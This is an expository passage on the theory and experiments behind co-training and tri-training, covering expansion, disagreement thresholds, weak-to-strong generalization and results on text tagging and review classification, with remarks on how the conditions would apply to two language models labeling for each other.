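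Two language models choosing between two answers would satisfy Abney's condition if, for each correct answer, at most half of each model's errors were on questions the other also got wrong. The condition is easier to meet on open-ended questions, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. In that case, the share of questions both models get wrong, plus the share on which they give the same wrong answer, must not exceed either model's error rate.

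### Expansion from confident examples

Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, started from what co-training needs, which is examples about which one classifier is confident and the other is not. They asked how weak the conditions on the data could be while still ensuring that such examples keep appearing.

In their setting, a classifier is either confident that an example is positive or has no opinion. At any point in training, each positive example falls into one of three groups, depending on whether both classifiers are confident about it, exactly one is, or neither is. The data are ε-expanding if, for every possible pair of confident sets,

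Pr(exactly one confident) ≥ ε × min[Pr(both confident), Pr(neither confident)],

where the probabilities are over positive examples and ε is greater than zero. As long as some examples are settled and some are untouched, there must be a reasonable number in between.

Suppose, for example, that course home pages have six kinds of page text, P1 to P6, and six kinds of link text, L1 to L6. P1 occurs only with L1 and L2, P2 only with L2 and L3, and so on around a ring to P6, which occurs only with L6 and L1. We assume that these twelve combinations are equally common. This is Blum and Mitchell's bipartite graph again, except that each node stands for a cluster of similar texts, so nodes recur even if no two pages are alike.

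A seed label makes the page classifier confident about P1. In each round, both classifiers train on every unlabeled example that at least one of them is already confident about. The last three columns count combinations.

| Round | Page texts known | Link texts known | Both confident | Exactly one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | P1 | none | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | P1 | L1, L2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
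| 2 | P6, P1, P2 | L1, L2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | P6, P1, P2 | L6, L1, L2, L3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | all but P4 | L6, L1, L2, L3 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | all but P4 | all | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | all | all | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, the link classifier learns link kinds L1 and L2 because both occur with pages of kind P1. In round 2, the page classifier learns page kinds P6 and P2 because they occur with those links. A single label reaches every kind of page and link in six rounds. In the worst case, a pair of confident sets has five combinations in "both", five in "neither" and two in between, so the ring has ε = 2/5 = 0.4.

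If the views were independent given the class, the link classifier would learn all six kinds from P1 in a single round. Balcan and colleagues show that weak dependence, in a form close to the one Diakonikolas and colleagues use, has nearly the same effect. Expansion explains why anyone would run co-training for thirty rounds, which neither of these assumptions does. But if the twelve combinations formed two separate rings of six, ε would be zero, and a label in one ring would never reach the other.

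Data can be expanding even when the two views are highly dependent. In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, each view is a list of d numbers, and the second view is a copy of the first with one randomly chosen number redrawn. These data are expanding with ε on the order of 1/d.

Their theorem states that co-training reaches any desired error rate e after a number of rounds on the order of

(1/ε) × log(1/e) + 1/(ε × r),

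where r is the share of examples about which at least one classifier is confident at the start. Low expansion and a small start therefore make training slower without making it fail.

Blum and Mitchell needed independent views and learners that tolerate noise. Balcan and colleagues need far less from the data but much more from the learners, which must never be confident and wrong. If the positive examples fill a rectangle, a learner can meet this requirement by drawing the smallest rectangle around the positives it has seen, which always lies inside the true one. But a single wrong label can stretch that rectangle far outside the true boundary. The theorem also requires the learners to be close to perfect in each round. For a final error rate of 5 percent on the ring, each classifier may miss at most 0.25 percent of the examples it trains on.

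Balcan and colleagues also worked out roughly how mistakes affect accuracy. They assume that a share η of examples pairs a positive text in one view with a negative text in the other. The learner then becomes confident that some negatives are positive, and this error spreads through the negative class by the same expansion. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, accuracy rises until the share of positives covered and the share of negatives wrongly covered add up to 1, then falls. If η is 1 percent, ε is 1 and the initial labels cover 1 percent of the positives, their equations give an accuracy of about 93 percent after nine rounds and 55 percent after thirteen.

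The calculation was tested on artificial graphs with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view, where each cluster in one view was connected to three in the other. At noise rates of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent, accuracy first rose and then dropped, roughly where the calculation predicted. In the equations, less noise delays the drop but doesn't prevent it, so training has to be stopped in time, and the agreement between the classifiers doesn't show when accuracy is about to fall.

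The theorem would apply to two language models if neither was ever confident in a wrong answer, and if each continued to be confident about some questions the other was unsure of. Language models seem unable to meet the first condition.

### When labels can reach every example

Expansion is sufficient for co-training to succeed but not necessary, because the inequality must hold for every pair of confident sets, including pairs that never come up in training. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, derived a condition that is both sufficient and necessary. They treat each view as a graph that connects examples a classifier would label alike, and co-training as spreading labels over both graphs together.

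The condition is simplest when neither graph connects examples of different classes. As in Blum and Mitchell's graph, one correct label then determines the labels of all the examples connected to it, so co-training succeeds exactly when every connected part of the combined graph contains a seed label. On the two separate rings, co-training fails with only one label but succeeds with one in each ring, even though the rings have zero expansion. Well-placed labels can therefore sometimes make up for a lack of expansion. Connections between classes cause more trouble because they spread wrong labels as easily as right ones.

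Wang and Zhou also dropped view sufficiency, which all the earlier guarantees for co-training relied on to some degree. A single view may not be enough to label an example, since a page may contain only a picture and a link may just read "click here". Wang and Zhou show that co-training can still improve the classifiers if the views provide diverse information, so that one classifier is often confident where the other is not. If a tenth of pages and a tenth of links are uninformative, but seldom for the same example, nearly every example still has at least one informative view. Exchanging labels can't help with examples where both views are uninformative.

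This result is closer to the case of two language models, neither of which can answer every question. For it to apply, each model would have to be reliably right on a good share of the questions that the other finds difficult. If the questions fall into groups and answers in one group do not help with another, the models would also have to start with some correct knowledge in every group.

### A student that outperforms its teacher

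Researchers have repeatedly found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers ends up more accurate than the weaker model, even though it should be able to copy the weaker model's mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains this result with a form of expansion that doesn't need two views.

A teacher might label a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise give no label. It would mislabel "incredible how dull this was" as positive, but correctly label the paraphrase "horribly dull, just horrible" as negative. If the student tends to give a review and its paraphrases the same label, copying the teacher's mistake on the first version would mean contradicting the teacher on the second. When most mistakes have many correctly labeled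 paraphrases, the student fits the teacher's labels best by correcting the mistakes.

Lang and colleagues make this precise for each class separately. Let α be the share of the teacher's labels in a class that are wrong. Expansion, with a constant c, means that if we take a large enough set of correctly labeled reviews that the student also gets right, and this set makes up a share x of all the correctly labeled ones, then more than a share cx of the mislabeled reviews have a neighbor in it. If the student always treats neighbors alike and does not stray too far from the teacher's labels, its true error rate on the reviews that the teacher labeled is at most

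(rate of disagreement with the teacher) + α(1 − 1.5c).

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20 percent of a class, the student disagrees with it on 20 percent, and c is 0.9. The student's error rate is then at most 20 − 7 = 13 percent, which is lower than the teacher's. Without expansion, we could only bound it at 40 percent. In this example, the bound rises by two thirds of a percentage point for every point of examples on which the student classifies some neighbors differently. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that agree with most neighbors instead of all of them, but it requires a stronger form of expansion.

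Unusually, the theorem allows the teacher's errors to follow any pattern that leaves them close to correctly labeled examples, as long as the teacher is right on more than half of the examples it labels in each class. The errors do not have to be random, and here none are, since the teacher always gives the same review the same label. If the teacher mislabels a whole topic, paraphrases included, the expansion between right and wrong labels disappears and nothing leads the student to depart from the teacher's labels.

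They tested the theory on IMDb film reviews with this rule as the teacher. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained language model's numerical representations of the text. Other models generated the paraphrases. The table gives results for the reviews the teacher labeled, and the student's error rate is from the worst of five runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
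| Teacher's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bound on the student's error rate | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error rate | 4% | 35% |

The bounds come from a tighter version of the formula. The student improved on its teacher where expansion was high and did slightly worse where it was low, as the bounds had suggested. On reviews the teacher had left unlabeled, the student misclassified 16 percent of the negative ones and 29 percent of the positive ones, so it had learned more than the two words. However, the experiment used only one dataset and one very simple teacher, and measuring expansion requires correct labels. The measured expansion is also only an estimate. Finding the worst-expanding set exactly is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues retrained the student on many samples and took the lowest expansion they saw.

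Blum and Mitchell's setting is a special case. If two examples count as neighbors when they share link text, a link classifier always gives neighbors the same label, and independence of the views gives the largest possible expansion, c = 1.

A weaker language model could teach a stronger one in this way only if most of the questions the weaker model gets wrong have rewordings that it answers correctly, and the stronger model answers the different wordings consistently. Even then, the theorem covers only one student learning from one fixed teacher. It doesn't cover two models that reward each other, because each update to one model changes the labels it gives the other.

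## Tri-training and other methods that need only one view

Few datasets come with two natural descriptions of every example. A patient record or a photograph has a single list of features. Splitting the list in two can work if many features carry the same information, but otherwise each half may contain too little information to classify the examples well.

Goldman and Zhou (2000), in *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Unlabeled Data*, removed the need for a second view by training two different learning algorithms on the same features and having each label examples for the other. Two algorithms can produce different classifiers from the same seed labels. For example, a decision tree tests one feature at a time, while naive Bayes combines the evidence from all features at once, so the two will make some different mistakes.

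Their method requires only that each classifier divide the examples into groups that it treats alike. A decision tree does this because all examples that reach the same leaf (the end of a series of questions) get the same class. The groups help in judging confidence, since a tree may be right on nearly all the seed examples at one leaf but only half of those at another.

### How much the learners must disagree

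Two classifiers that always agree cannot learn from each other. If they disagree a lot, each may learn from the other but may also pick up its mistakes. Wang and Zhou worked out how much disagreement is enough for the benefit to outweigh the harm from those mistakes. Their analysis covers two classes and applies whether the disagreement comes from two views or two algorithms.

In Wang and Zhou's version of the process, each classifier trains on the seed labels and the other classifier's pseudo-labels, but not on its own pseudo-labels as in Blum and Mitchell's version. Each classifier chooses at random which examples to label. Wang and Zhou treat this as the worst case, because choosing confident examples should reduce wrong labels if the confidence scores are at all informative.

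Suppose a learner has 100 seed labels and 1,000 pseudo-labels from a peer that is wrong 20 percent of the time, and it chooses the rule that contradicts the fewest labels. The correct rule contradicts about 200 pseudo-labels and no seed labels. A wrong rule that errs on 10 percent of examples and disagrees with the peer on 15 percent contradicts about 10 seed labels and 150 pseudo-labels, 160 in all, so the learner chooses it over the correct rule. With only 100 pseudo-labels, the correct rule contradicts about 20 labels and the wrong one about 25, so the learner chooses the correct rule.

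Let d be the share of examples on which a wrong rule and the peer disagree, and e2 the peer's error rate. Each pseudo-label adds d − e2, on average, to the evidence against the rule. If d is larger than e2, more pseudo-labels help the learner reject the rule. If d is smaller, they make the rule look better. This happens in the example, where the pseudo-labels outweigh the 100 seed labels once there are more than 200 of them.

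These are averages, and a real sample varies around them. Wang and Zhou therefore add an allowance that grows with the square root of the number of labels. Suppose the seed labels are numerous enough to guarantee an error rate of at most e1 by themselves. After one round with l seed labels and u pseudo-labels, the new error rate is, with high probability, at most

e1 × √(1 + u/l) − (u/l) × (d − e2),

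where d is now the disagreement between the retrained classifier and the peer that supplied the labels. Since √(1 + x) is always less than 1 + x/2 for positive x, the bound is below e1 whenever

d > e2 + e1/2.

The difference d − e2 estimates how much useful information the peer supplies. It is the share of examples on which the peer's answer differs minus the share on which the peer is wrong. If both error rates are 20 percent, u equals l, and d is 32 percent, the bound falls from 20 to 16.3 percent. If d is instead 25 percent, the bound rises to 23.3 percent and does not guarantee an improvement.

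For the other classifier to improve as well, the disagreement between the two must exceed e1 + e2/2. Under Wang and Zhou's assumptions, retraining cannot increase disagreement, so the guarantee can apply to both classifiers only if their initial disagreement rate is above the larger of e1 + e2/2 and e2 + e1/2. Even then, the disagreement can drop too far during the first round of retraining.

For two classifiers with the same error rate and independent errors, the comparison looks like this:

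| Error rate of each | Disagreement rate | Disagreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | more than 15% |
| 20% | 32% | more than 30% |
| 25% | 37.5% | more than 37.5% |
| 30% | 42% | more than 45% |

If two classifiers each have error rate e and their errors are fully independent, they disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − e). This exceeds 1.5e only if e is below one quarter, so even independent errors are not enough for classifiers that are wrong at least 25 percent of the time.

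We can also state the threshold in terms of shared errors. The disagreement rate is e1 + e2 minus twice the fraction of examples that both classifiers get wrong, so the two must share fewer than a quarter of the more accurate one's errors. For two equally accurate classifiers, Abney's condition allowed up to half. Abney's result lets us use disagreement to bound the error of existing classifiers, while Wang and Zhou's concerns whether further training will improve them. Two language models that choose between two answers would have to meet the stricter limit of a quarter.

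The threshold does not rule out using a single view. Wang and Zhou show that, for any two error rates below one half, a pair of classifiers with those error rates can disagree at any rate between their difference and their sum. For example, two classifiers that are each wrong on 20 percent of examples could disagree on anywhere from none to 40 percent of them. Experiments are needed to find out how often a given pair of algorithms will produce classifiers that disagree.

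### Disagreement in experiments

An earlier paper by the same authors, *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* (2007), contains such measurements. They trained a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin, and a naive Bayes classifier on the same features. In each round, each classifier labeled its most confident examples for the other. The table shows one setting for each of three datasets, with error rates in percent before training and after 50 rounds, averaged over 20 runs. The last column applies the threshold from the later theorem to the initial error rates.

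| Data | Seed labels | Support vector machine | Naive Bayes | Initial disagreement | Disagreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgames | 100 | 9.6 → 9.7 | 18.6 → 13.6 | 17.8 | 23.4 |
| Mushrooms | 6 | 17.3 → 13.0 | 16.8 → 13.4 | 6.0 | 25.7 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 20 | 43.2 → 42.4 | 43.3 → 42.4 | 19.7 | 64.9 |

None of the three pairs disagreed enough for the theorem's guarantee to apply, and the same is true of the other twelve settings in the table, including six with two views. Still, 26 of the 30 error rates fell, and the other four rose by at most 0.4 points. That much disagreement is therefore not necessary for improvement, at least when classifiers choose confident examples instead of random ones, and the theorem doesn't explain most of these results.

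Initial disagreement also did not predict which datasets would show gains. The mushroom classifiers disagreed least, and both improved by more than three points. On the chess data, the weaker classifier learned from the stronger one, but the stronger one did not improve. The tic-tac-toe classifiers disagreed on a fifth of examples but barely improved. They were also less accurate than always answering "negative", which would be wrong on only 35 percent of the examples, so they had little useful information to give each other.

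In a later experiment, Wang and Zhou used only the page text from Blum and Mitchell's course pages and paired a support vector machine with either a neural network or naive Bayes. The support vector machine disagreed more with naive Bayes and also improved more with it, for each of three numbers of seed labels. This fits the theory better. But the two partners differed in other ways too, so disagreement may not be the whole explanation.

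### Why the gains stop

Two classifiers can teach each other only if they disagree, and the teaching reduces their disagreement. Suppose classifier A receives new labels from classifier B and retrains. The old A was the rule that contradicted the fewest old labels, and the new A is the rule that contradicts the fewest old and new labels combined. The new A can't contradict fewer old labels than the old A did, so it must contradict no more of the new ones, since otherwise the old A would have the lower total. The new labels are B's answers on randomly chosen examples, so on average the new A disagrees with B no more often than the old A did.

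This is Wang and Zhou's second theorem. They also prove that the disagreement rate and both error rates converge over many rounds. If the disagreement nears zero, each classifier receives the labels it would have given itself, and the process becomes self-training.

The 2007 paper describes an extreme case in which pseudo-labels vastly outnumber seed labels. The student's training data are then almost entirely the teacher's answers, and the rule that fits them best is the teacher itself, so the student ends up with roughly the teacher's error rate, however many examples it is trained on.

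Even when the views are conditionally independent, the guarantee soon stops applying. If both classifiers start with error rates of 10 percent, the condition holds until they reach 6.25 percent. For any initial error rate up to one sixth, it stops holding when the error has fallen to between half and three quarters of its starting value. This guarantee is weaker than the one Blum and Mitchell proved under independence, but it applies to a procedure closer to what people use in practice.

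The theorem on disagreement assumes that each learner finds the rule with the fewest contradictions, which real algorithms only approximate. When Wang and Zhou ran co-training on the course pages with 12 seed labels, disagreement rose for several rounds before it fell. They suggest that the first classifiers were simple and had each learned only a small part of the task, so new labels at first let them develop differently.

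Disagreement between the classifiers can be measured without labels, so it can be used to decide when to stop training. In the 2007 experiments, the stopping point was the round at which the disagreement rate had changed by less than 0.1 percentage points over three consecutive rounds. For the mushroom data with six seed labels, this was round 32, when the classifiers' error rates were 13.0 and 12.9 percent. After another 18 rounds, the first was unchanged and the second had risen to 13.4 percent. On a dataset of web advertisements, the stopping point came somewhat early, at error rates of 8.6 and 7.5 percent, and ten more rounds would have lowered both by 0.7 percentage points. A stable disagreement rate shows that the classifiers have little left to learn from each other, which can happen at any level of accuracy.

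### Tri-training

A method that uses two classifiers needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. Goldman and Yan Zhou used ten-fold cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of the seed labels, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every tenth has been tested on. In *Tri-training*, Zhi-Hua Zhou (Wang's coauthor) and Li (2005) added a third classifier instead. They objected that repeated cross-validation is slow and that its results vary too much when there are few seed labels. For instance, with 30 seed labels and a true accuracy of 80 percent, the typical error in the estimate would be about seven percentage points.

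Tri-training needs only one learning algorithm, and any algorithm will do. It works as follows:

1. Draw three bootstrap samples from the seed examples. A bootstrap sample is as large as the original set, but the draw is random and can pick the same example more than once.
2. Train one classifier on each sample.
3. For each classifier, collect the unlabeled examples on which the other two agree. Their shared answer becomes a candidate pseudo-label.
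4. Estimate how often the other two are wrong when they agree, using the seed labels.
5. Apply an acceptance test to the candidates. If there are too many of them, keep a random subset.
6. If the candidates pass, retrain the classifier on all the seed labels plus the accepted pseudo-labels.
7. Return all examples to the unlabeled pool and repeat from step 3 until no classifier changes.
8. Classify new examples by a majority vote of the three.

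Each bootstrap sample leaves out a different set of seed examples, about 37 percent of them on average. The three classifiers initially differ only because they are trained on these different samples. If they were identical, tri-training would reduce to self-training.

Because step 7 returns the examples to the pool, the method keeps a wrong label in the next round only if two classifiers still agree on it.

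Agreement replaces the confidence scores of the earlier methods, but it is less reliable when the classifiers make the same errors. Suppose there are two classes and each classifier is wrong on 20 percent of examples. If the errors are independent, two classifiers agree on 68 percent of examples and are wrong on 5.9 percent of those. If instead both are wrong on 12 percent of all examples, they agree on 84 percent and are wrong on 14.3 percent of those. Three classifiers trained with the same algorithm on overlapping data are likely to be closer to the second case.

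#### The acceptance test

The test comes from Angluin and Laird's theory of learning with random label noise. In their result, the number of labels needed for an error rate of ε is proportional to

1/(ε²(1 − 2η)²),

where η is the share of labels that are wrong. Turning this around, m labels with noise rate η are worth as much as m(1 − 2η)² correct ones. At 20 percent noise, a hundred labels are worth 36.

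If w of the m labels are wrong, then η = w/m, and the value of the set is

(m − 2w)²/m.

As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, this grows when m increases, and it also grows when w decreases. A classifier's new training set is therefore sure to be worth more than its last one if it has more pseudo-labels in total and fewer wrong ones. With n for the number of pseudo-labels and e for their estimated error rate, the test is

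n(new) > n(old) and e(new) × n(new) < e(old) × n(old).

Suppose that in the last round a classifier received 100 pseudo-labels with an estimated error rate of 20 percent, so about 20 were wrong. In this round the estimate is 15 percent. The classifier must receive more than 100 new pseudo-labels, with an estimated total of fewer than 20 wrong, so it can take at most 133. If the other two classifiers agree on 120 examples, it takes them all. If they agree on 1,000, it takes a random 133. If they agree on 90, or if the estimated error rate is 22 percent, it takes none and stays as it was.

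With 100 seed labels, the last round's training set was equivalent to 128 correct labels by the formula, and the new one with 133 pseudo-labels is equivalent to 160. Using all 1,000 pseudo-labels would raise this to 582. The test guarantees an improvement but not the largest one, and it excludes many labels that would be acceptable under the theory behind it.

That caution may still be sensible, because the formula assumes random errors, and mistakes that two classifiers share can all favor the same wrong rule. There would be about 150 such shared mistakes among 1,000 pseudo-labels, enough to outweigh 100 seed labels, but only about 20 among 133.

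The weak point is the estimate of e. Zhou and Li say that the error on unlabeled examples is difficult to estimate, so they measure it on the seed examples and assume that the two sets have the same distribution. But from the first retraining onward, each classifier has been trained on all the seed examples, and a decision tree detailed enough to fit its training data will make almost no errors on them. The estimated error would then be close to zero even if the pseudo-labels were poor. Holding back some seed labels for testing would avoid this but leave fewer for training.

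#### Results

Zhou and Li tested the method on standard datasets from the UCI repository and on web-page classification, using decision trees, neural networks and naive Bayes. They report that tri-training used unlabeled data effectively and sometimes beat a vote of three classifiers trained with the correct labels for all the unlabeled examples. One possible cause is chance variation between small training sets. Better labels can't be the cause, since a pseudo-label is at best correct.

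Tri-training's final vote can reduce errors even without unlabeled data. If three classifiers each had an error rate of 20 percent and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be wrong on only 10.4 percent of examples. In practice their errors are never fully independent, so the gain from voting is smaller, but a fair test of the unlabeled data still has to compare tri-training with a vote of the three initial classifiers rather than with a single classifier.

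Søgaard (2010), in *Simple semi-supervised training of part-of-speech taggers*, compared tri-training with self-training for identifying the part of speech of each word in newspaper text. An existing program, SVMTool, already did this with 97.15 percent accuracy. Søgaard trained decision trees to correct its output, using SVMTool's answer for each word and which of about 500 automatically formed clusters the word belonged to. The data contained 44,472 labeled words and 1,170,811 unlabeled ones.

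Tri-training raised accuracy to 97.27 percent and self-training to 97.26. Tri-training labeled about 155 more of the 129,281 test words correctly than SVMTool did, but only about 13 more than self-training. With a weaker starting program, both methods raised accuracy from 96.31 to 96.36 percent. A single classifier trained on its own labels therefore got nearly all of the benefit of unlabeled data.

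Søgaard's count of pseudo-labels suggests why. In the largest round, each tree received 1,170,811 of them on average, which is every word in the unlabeled text. For that to happen, each pair of trees must have agreed on every word, so in that round the three trees were the same for practical purposes. The simplified algorithm that Søgaard prints also leaves out the acceptance test. (Tri-training later helped to train parsers for languages with little labeled text, though *Revisiting Tri-training of Dependency Parsers* (2021) found that pretrained word representations helped more.)

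### Keeping the learners different

Søgaard also tried tri-training with disagreement, in which two classifiers label an example for the third only if the third gives a different answer. This is meant to strengthen each classifier where it is weak and to avoid filling its training set with easy examples.

If three classifiers with independent error rates of 20 percent label 1,000 examples, two of them agree on 680 and are wrong on 40 of those. The third classifier already gives the same answer on 520 of the 680, so those labels would only confirm its answers. On the other 160, the pair is right 128 times and can correct the third classifier, and wrong 32 times and can mislead it. Training the third classifier on only these 160 examples keeps all of the corrections with about a quarter of the labels, but 20 percent of the labels are wrong, compared with 5.9 percent of the full 680.

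In Søgaard's experiment, the variant reached the same 97.27 percent as ordinary tri-training but used an average of 173 pseudo-labels per tree in its largest round instead of more than a million, which made it much faster. The other million labels seem to have added almost nothing, as we would expect if the trees already agreed on them.

The variant makes better use of existing disagreement but doesn't create any. Lack of disagreement is a more pressing problem with neural networks, because two large networks trained on the same images can easily become near copies of each other. In *Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Recognition*, Qiao and colleagues (2018) use a training objective designed to keep two networks different. They train the networks to give similar class probabilities on unlabeled images, but also train each one to correctly classify adversarial examples made to fool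 the other. These are images with small changes calculated to make a particular network fail. If the two networks were identical, an image that fooled one would fool both, so the objective penalizes networks that become too alike.

This ensures that the networks have different weaknesses to artificial changes. The theorems on co-training instead require the networks to make different mistakes on ordinary images. The two properties may well occur together, but the objective enforces only the first.

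*Tri-net for Semi-Supervised Deep Learning* (2018) adapts tri-training to neural networks. Training three full networks would take a lot of computation, so tri-net has one shared part that extracts features from an image and three smaller modules that classify them. As in tri-training, two modules label images for the third. The modules differ in depth and structure, and each starts from its own version of the labeled set. The algorithm makes each version by adding random noise to the labels, so that they are no longer exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

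The modules still grow more alike as they teach each other, as Wang and Zhou's theorem predicts. To make them differ again, Tri-net periodically trains each module on its own noisy version of the labeled set, every three rounds once it is using all the unlabeled images. This requires correct labels, so models that train only on each other's answers can't do it.

Tri-net also filters the pseudo-labels. Two modules must agree on a label, and their average confidence must exceed a threshold, which starts at 95 percent for the CIFAR-10 photographs. To remove uncertain labels, the algorithm then repeats the prediction nine times while randomly switching off parts of the network, and discards the label if the prediction changes more than three times. A wrong label passes this check if the network predicts it consistently, and the three modules can easily share such a mistake because they rely on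 the same extracted features.

With 4,000 labeled images from CIFAR-10, tri-net had an error rate of 8.45 percent, or 8.30 percent when it started from a network already trained by another semi-supervised method. A year later, Arazo and colleagues trained a single network on blended images and got an error rate of 7.2 percent with the same number of labels. The comparison is rough because the networks and training schedules differed, but it indicates that a single network can do at least as well as three that label data for each other, if something else keeps it from becoming too confident in its own mistakes.

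## What experiments on text found when the assumptions failed

Blum and Mitchell's web-page experiment did not show how much of the gain came from having two views. One way to find out is to take two collections of documents that contain the same two classes and join each document in the first to a random document of the same class in the second, which guarantees that the two views are independent.

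*Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (Nigam and Ghani, 2000) compared a dataset built to have independent views with text that had a natural split and text whose words were divided at random. With independent views, co-training did significantly better than expectation-maximization (EM), which needs only one view. EM uses a single classifier to estimate the class probabilities of every unlabeled example, retrains it with those estimates in place of labels, and repeats until the estimates settle. On text with no natural split, co-training with an artificial one could still do better than methods that used no split.

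A random split does not make the views independent, but on text it can leave both views sufficient. A course home page contains many words that suggest a course, and a random half of the vocabulary will usually include several of them. The result encouraged many researchers to split features at random, according to Du, Ling and Zhou (2010), in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*

Du and his coauthors tried 20 random splits on each of 30 standard datasets, mostly tables of measurements and categories rather than text. They compared co-training with a classifier trained on the seed labels alone. Co-training was significantly better on 137 of the 600 splits, significantly worse on 132, and not significantly different on the other 331.

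The two studies' results differ because their data differ in redundancy. Co-training won on all or nearly all splits of two medical datasets, in which any single feature predicted the class with more than 70 percent accuracy. It lost on all 20 splits of a chess dataset, where most single features reached only about 55 percent. A random split works when almost any handful of features is enough to predict the class, which is common in text but much less so elsewhere.

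### Checking the assumptions

Du and colleagues also asked whether someone with a new dataset could test for sufficiency and independence before running co-training. To test sufficiency, they trained one classifier on each view and one on both together, and recorded the highest of the three error rates. To test independence, they took the examples of one class and trained a classifier to predict each feature in one view from all of the other view. If the views are independent, the classifier should do no better than always guessing the feature's most common value. They measured dependence as the largest improvement over such guessing, across all features and both classes.

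On Blum and Mitchell's course pages, the shortfall in sufficiency was 12 percentage points and the dependence was 15. The table gives the averages for the 600 random splits in the same units.

| Effect of co-training | Splits | Shortfall in sufficiency | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 137 | 19 | 16 |
| No significant difference | 331 | 28 | 23 |
| Worse | 132 | 28 | 30 |

When co-training did harm, the two views were on average about as sufficient as when it made no difference, but they were more dependent on each other. This fits the theory, but the averages mix very different datasets, so other differences between the datasets could explain the result. Co-training succeeded on every split with a shortfall below 8 points and dependence below 22, but all of those splits came from the same two medical datasets.

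When Du and colleagues searched for the split that minimized the sum of the two measures, co-training won on 13 datasets, lost on one and made no significant difference on 16. But the search used the correct labels for the whole dataset, and having those would make co-training unnecessary. When they repeated the search using only the small labeled sets that co-training started from, with about 3 to 18 examples each, co-training won on eight datasets and lost on five. EM, which needs no split, had the same totals.

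The independence test had become useless, because a classifier trained on a handful of examples barely predicts better than guessing, which makes any two views look independent. The test gave a dependence of zero or almost zero on 28 of the 30 datasets. The sufficiency estimates ranged from 1 to 56 points and changed a lot with the choice of labeled examples.

An artificial dataset with 20 features in two independent groups of ten showed the same problem. With 1,000 labeled examples, the search put 19 of the 20 features in the right group. With 20 examples, it mixed the groups thoroughly and still measured a dependence of zero. Some mixed splits also had a measured dependence of zero with all 1,000 examples, so the test can miss weak dependence even when labels are plentiful.

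### Two taggers that came to share their errors

Co-training can be tested without separate views by giving two different part-of-speech taggers the same sentences. Clark, Curran and Osborne (2003) did this in *Bootstrapping POS taggers using Unlabelled Data* with TnT, which chooses a tag from the word and the two tags before it, and C&C, which also uses the words on either side. In each round, each tagger labeled 500 new newspaper sentences for the other.

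They compared two ways of using these sentences. Naive co-training adds all of them to the other tagger's training data. Agreement-based co-training draws up to 100 random subsets, retrains the tagger on each, and keeps the subset that makes the two taggers agree most often on unlabeled text. This directly applies Dasgupta and colleagues' theorem, because if agreement limits error, choosing data that raise agreement should lower error. The table shows accuracy in percent after 50 rounds.

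| Training | TnT | C&C |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hand-tagged sentences | 81.3 | 73.2 |
| Self-training from those 50 | 82.2 | no change |
| Agreement-based co-training | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Naive co-training | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| 500 hand-tagged sentences | 91.0 | 88.3 |

Although the two taggers shared many features, exchanging labels helped them much more than self-training did. In the shorter run, selecting for agreement brought no further benefit and required far more retraining. In a longer run, it gave slightly higher accuracy, with the taggers reaching 86.0 and 85.9 percent, compared with 85.4 percent for both when they exchanged labels without this selection.

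Clark and colleagues conclude that their results support the theory that raising agreement reduces error. Accuracy and agreement did rise together, but agreement rose much further, from 73 to about 97 percent under both methods. If the taggers' errors had been independent, taggers that disagreed on 3 percent of words would each have been wrong on at most about 3 percent, but each was still wrong on about 15 percent.

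In the longer naive run, the taggers agreed on 99 percent of words, and each was wrong on 14.6 percent. Since they disagreed on only 1 percent, they must have given the same wrong tag to at least 13.6 percent of words, which is about 93 percent of each tagger's errors. These figures are approximate because agreement and accuracy were measured on different sentences from the same newspaper. Before co-training, the taggers disagreed on 27 percent of words, which was about equal to C&C's error rate and above TnT's, as the theorem would require. Training on each other's labels then removed most of the disagreement without removing most of the errors.

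That run used 230,000 machine-tagged sentences. Tagging another 450 sentences by hand would have helped TnT more, since it reached 91.0 percent with 500 hand-tagged sentences and no unlabeled text.

### Tri-training against newer methods

By 2018, researchers had proposed many neural methods for learning from unlabeled text, but few had compared them with older ones. *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift* (Ruder and Plank, 2018) tested self-training and tri-training on small neural networks. The networks had correct labels for only one kind of text and had to learn about another kind from unlabeled examples.

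One task was to decide whether Amazon reviews were positive. In one case, the training data were labeled book reviews and unlabeled reviews of kitchen equipment. The other task was to tag the words in emails, weblogs and three other kinds of web text after training on 30,060 hand-tagged newspaper sentences. The tri-training in these experiments left out Zhou and Li's acceptance test, as Søgaard's had. The table gives average accuracy on the new kinds of text, in percent.

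| Method | Reviews | Tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled text only | 76.14 | 90.54 |
| Tri-training | 79.05 | 90.92 |
| Asymmetric tri-training | 78.39 | 90.39 |
| Multi-task tri-training | 79.15 | 90.40 |

Asymmetric tri-training, a neural method from the year before, uses two classifiers to label examples for a third, which alone gives the final answers. Ruder and Plank's own method, multi-task tri-training, has three classifiers that share most of their parameters, which made training five to six times faster. A penalty discourages two of them from relying on the same features. Multi-task tri-training narrowly scored best on reviews, but on tagging both newer methods did slightly worse than using no unlabeled text. Of the three methods, only plain tri-training helped on both tasks. FLORS, an older program with features designed for unfamiliar text, scored higher on tagging, at 91.53 percent.

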